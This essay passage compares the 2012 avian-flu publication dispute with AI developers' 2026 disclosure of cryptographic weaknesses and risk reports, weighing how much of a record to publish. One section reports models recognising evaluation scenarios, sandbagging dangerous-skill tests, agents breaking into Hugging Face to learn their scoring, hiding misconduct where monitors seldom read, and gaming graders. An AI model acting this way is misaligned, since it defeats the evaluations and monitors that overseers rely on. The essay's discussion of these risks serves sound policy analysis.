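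According to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright said that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. Ebright thought the experiments should never have taken place, but he saw little to gain from restricting the papers and thought it was more urgent to make the laboratories safer.

Export control law made selective sharing even harder. GBH's *bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only if researchers share their results openly. When the two teams reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, American and Dutch controls took effect. Foreign experts at the board's next meeting needed special export licences to read the revised papers, and could read them only on paper copies that they had to return.

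Restricting the results also posed a diplomatic problem. Under an international agreement, countries that supply flu samples are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* notes that some of these countries might have seen restricted results as a breach of the agreement and become less willing to send samples.

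Letting METR read an unredacted report is much easier than sharing the flu details would have been. The company has to trust only a few people who will write an opinion, whereas the flu details had to reach laboratories in many countries that would use them in their own work. The failure in 2012 is therefore weak evidence against vetted review, but better evidence that AI developers will struggle to give dangerous findings to every hospital, power company or software maker that could use them for defence.

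### The board reverses its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers, unpublished data and a classified briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought that the papers' findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and that withholding them might damage the international cooperation that flu monitoring depends on.

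The minority concluded that the same revised paper by Fouchier was "immediately and directly enabling". It thought the modified viruses appeared to be as harmful as the original strain. It accepted that the information might eventually help, but doubted that existing monitoring was good enough to use it soon. It also feared that officials would concentrate on the mutations seen in the laboratory and miss different ones in nature.

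The majority thought that the details would help attackers little and defenders considerably, while the minority thought the reverse. Suppose that the yearly chance of a successful attack is 2% if the details stay secret, and would be 2.5% if they were published but defenders did not use them. Publication would make people safer only if the details allowed defenders to prevent more than a fifth of attacks, since preventing exactly a fifth would bring the chance back to 2%. These numbers are invented, and the Congressional Research Service observes that no generally accepted method exists for estimating the real ones.

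If only defenders had the details, the chance in this example would fall to 1.6%, lower than under either secrecy or publication. This helps explain why both sides of the board called for a secure way to share sensitive findings.

The board's document is a useful model for AI panels. It contains the vote, the majority's case and a full statement of the dissent, without describing a usable method or naming any voter. But readers could not tell which side was right about how dangerous Fouchier's viruses were, because the answer depended on data they had not yet seen and partly on a classified briefing.

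The document also seems to have left out one of the reasons for the change. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told GBH that officials had told members the details could not be shared with only some people. That seemed to leave publishing everything or nothing, which GBH describes as a big reason for the new advice. Another member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp much the same. The majority wrote in its findings that a sharing mechanism was badly needed, but not that the lack of one had influenced the vote. Someone who read only the published rationale would conclude that the papers had turned out to be less dangerous than the board first thought, and would not learn that the board's preferred option was no longer available.

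One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, went further than the published minority view. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that Osterholm, who had voted to publish only one of the papers, sent his criticisms of the meeting to the National Institutes of Health. According to the Congressional Research Service, he believed that a flawed review had led to flawed decisions. The board could publish its members' scientific disagreements without names, but the public learned of this complaint about its procedure because Osterholm was willing to make it under his name.

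Dutch export controls further delayed Fouchier's paper, but both journals eventually published the research. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment, which favoured full publication, and its editors decided not to consider redacting key details from future papers. Years without an attack cannot show that this was the right decision, because an attack might have been unlikely whether or not the details were published.

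### Weaknesses in encryption found by AI

AI developers faced a similar choice in 2026, when their models began to find flaws in the mathematics that keeps online data private. The developers published some of these findings in full and withheld others.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked only against a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic later published papers on some of the newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers, after briefing many cryptographers. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) described the attack in one of these papers as apparently too slow to be practical even on a large quantum computer.

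Anthropic and OpenAI handled a third group of findings differently, restricting access to them and deciding not to publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, but did not identify the affected algorithms.

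This was close to publishing only a conclusion, and the case for it is fairly strong. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a quick software update cannot remove them. People have to replace the encryption, which can take years. Defenders know what to replace it with, since the companies say the US government's standards for quantum-resistant encryption rely on different mathematics. A bank can start replacing its encryption without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

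But the bank doesn't know which of its systems to replace first, and it received mixed signals about how urgent the work was. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement with two other agencies it said it had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true of a slow-moving danger, but outsiders couldn't work out how they fitted together without the evidence. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

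Rumours also spread in the absence of an official explanation. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early alarm came from people misreading a remark by Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies probably had important discoveries they hadn't published. A short official explanation early on might have prevented some of the confusion, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

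Withholding the timelines is harder to justify than withholding the methods. A rival might learn from the timelines how difficult the discovery was, but outsiders could also use them to check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". A trusted outsider could confirm how many days each company took to report them without publishing the dates.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that testing cryptography to its limits strengthens it, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument implies that secrecy only delays rivals. Suppose a rival would take two years to find the same weakness. Suppose also that defenders would need three years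 to replace their systems if they knew only that a problem existed, but 18 months if they knew which systems were affected. Withholding the names of those systems would then leave a year in which the rival could attack. Telling defenders would close that gap, provided it did not help the rival find the weakness sooner.

### Proving that a danger is real without revealing it

Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether a danger is real. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete, fast attack on a signature scheme is easy to verify, because its discoverers can share the code and let anyone confirm that it forges signatures on messages they choose. A subtler attack that only saves time is harder to check. Its discoverers may be able to give a computer-checkable proof, but human experts often still have to confirm that it proves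 the right statement.

The best evidence of a complete attack is the attack itself, which is also the most dangerous thing to publish. Sometimes the discoverers can prove that an attack works without publishing it. If they have broken a signature scheme, for example, they could ask a reviewer to choose a message, then return a valid forged signature for it and keep the code to themselves. A panel could similarly let a vetted reviewer set up a practice network and watch the model break in, then publish only the reviewer's account. But a panel can't demonstrate a judgement this way. If it thinks that a model would fail against real defences, a reviewer still has to examine the panel's reasons.

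It is easier to keep a record secret and prove later that it hasn't changed. Before Anthropic published its paper on quantum-resistant encryption, Charles Hoskinson, one of the people it had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the title. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text but cannot turn back into the text, so he could later prove that he had already known the title. An AI developer could publish a hash of its full deliberation record on the day of the verdict. If it released the record ten years later, readers could confirm that nobody had rewritten it since.

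But Hoskinson's secret did not last long. Aaronson describes how Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the fingerprint. A developer could prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it. Redactions are harder to protect. If a developer blacks out three words in a technical paragraph, AI can try likely replacements quickly and cheaply, though there is no fingerprint to confirm which is right. In 2012, the WHO's experts worried that skilled scientists could fill in the gaps in the flu papers, and far more people can now get help from AI to do so.

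### Tests that models can learn from

Publishing an AI evaluation carries a risk that publishing a flu experiment did not. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so if a test and its answers are online, a later model may have memorised them.

Suppose the hypothetical panel published 20 of its 40 tasks with solutions, and a later model could solve 30% of such tasks without having seen the solutions. It should score about 12 out of 40. If it had memorised the published solutions, it would solve all 20 of those tasks and about 6 of the others, for a score of 26. That is above the threshold of 20, so the developer would impose stricter safeguards on a model that didn't need them. But the developer could detect the memorisation by comparing the model's scores on the published and unpublished tasks.

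Tests of a model's behaviour can make it look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error. If a model recognises a scenario designed to tempt it into misconduct, it may behave well there and badly elsewhere. METR worried about this with Claude Opus 4.6. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills if it had learned what a high score would lead to. These concerns are no longer only theoretical. In August 2026, METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had apparently done so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

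The passages that create this risk differ from those that would help a human attacker. If a dissenter writes that monitors rarely read the end of long logs, the remark would be of little use to a human attacker, but it could teach a later model where to hide misconduct. Minutes in which panel members discuss what makes a test look artificial could help a model recognise one. Because these passages are part of the panel's reasoning, removing the attack logs would not remove this risk.

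Developers can reduce the problem without hiding how they test. Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even when everyone knows how they work, as long as the key is secret. A developer could likewise publish the skills it tests, the scoring rules and the time limit but keep the tasks private. It could release old tasks after replacing them. Some test designers also put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data. This protects a test only if every developer uses the filter and nobody copies the material without the string.

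Publishing scoring rules calls for more caution than publishing other technical details, because a model with access to a grader's exact workings can produce outputs that score well without showing the intended behaviour. Readers need to know what counts as success but seldom need the grader's code. A vetted reviewer can check that the code matches the published description.

### How much of the record needs protection

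Some technical detail is dangerous to publish, but biological research suggests that it is a small part of the total. After the flu dispute, the National Institutes of Health reviewed 785 projects that used particularly dangerous germs or toxins and found that 10 of them raised serious concerns about misuse. In an earlier study that Holtcamp describes, reviewers flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations, then decided on closer inspection that none contained anything people could readily use to harm the public. AI risk assessments would contain a higher share of dangerous material, because assessors look for dangerous abilities. Even so, publishing only the conclusions would mostly withhold harmless text.

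Developers' current practice is consistent with this. When they publish evaluations of biological and cyber-attack skills, they commonly give scores and a general description of the tests, but leave out most of the questions, the model's dangerous answers and any working attack code. They usually cite misuse, commercial secrecy and the need to keep the tests usable. In the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, however, only one of the five redactions was for public safety.

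Publishing only a conclusion doesn't remove the danger either. Following the board's original advice would still have revealed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which might have encouraged someone to try. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices that people are hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. By that reasoning, even a marked deletion is a small clue. Developers should still mark deletions, because a general label such as "attack method removed" gives an attacker little information beyond what the report's subject already reveals.

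Excessive secrecy harms defenders. In 2005 US health officials asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open research makes people safer in the end. Dairies and regulators could then consider the weakness, but so could anyone planning an attack. The journal's argument is strongest when defenders can act quickly, and weaker when nobody yet knows how to stop the danger.

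That difference also affects when a developer can release a dangerous passage. Once software makers have fixed the flaws behind the nine successful break-ins, the old logs become much less useful to attackers, who may still learn general techniques from them. A method for making a disease more dangerous could remain harmful for decades. A fixed delay therefore suits technical detail poorly. The developer could instead name an event that would allow release, such as a completed repair, and a date by which a reviewer will check whether it has happened.

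Someone other than the developer has to judge whether each deletion is necessary, because people who control secrets benefit from keeping them. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders access to classified information is "the chief source of their power". METR reviewed Anthropic's deletions, but California's law does not require an outside review.

Scientists can be biased in the other direction. Bostrom expects scholars to favour their own fields, and the group in Geneva, mostly flu researchers, preferred full publication when the security-minded board in Washington still wanted redactions. A developer could predict much of a reviewer's answer from the reviewer's profession, though this doesn't prove either group wrong. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid has also warned that scientists may lack the security training to judge what is dangerous. One reviewer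 from the technical field and one from security could each record an opinion on every deletion before seeing the other's.

METR also asks whether each deletion is material, because counting deletions is not enough. Bostrom notes that lawyers sometimes hide an incriminating document by handing over many irrelevant ones. A developer that published 990 harmless pages and removed 10 would appear very open, even if those 10 contained the only evidence against its verdict. When a dangerous passage is also important evidence, the developer can replace it with an abstract version, such as "the model completed a step that experts had expected to stop it". The same point appears in Claude Mythos 5's review of Anthropic's August report.

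Arrangements of this kind take time to set up, and in the flu dispute that work began too late. The board had urged officials to identify dangerous research before a paper was ready for a journal, but in 2011 the National Institutes of Health learned how sensitive the results were only when the authors submitted them. In a survey that Holtcamp describes, only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy for such papers. US policy then moved towards earlier control. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a 2013 framework under which officials had to weigh the risks of certain flu experiments before funding them, and could fund only those whose results they expected researchers to share broadly.

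Before testers start work, an AI developer can choose reviewers with the right clearances, agree with software makers and health agencies on how to send them urgent findings, and decide which results it will publish whatever they turn out to be. If it waits until a model has found something dangerous, it may face the choice the biosecurity board thought it had in March 2012, between telling everyone and telling no one.
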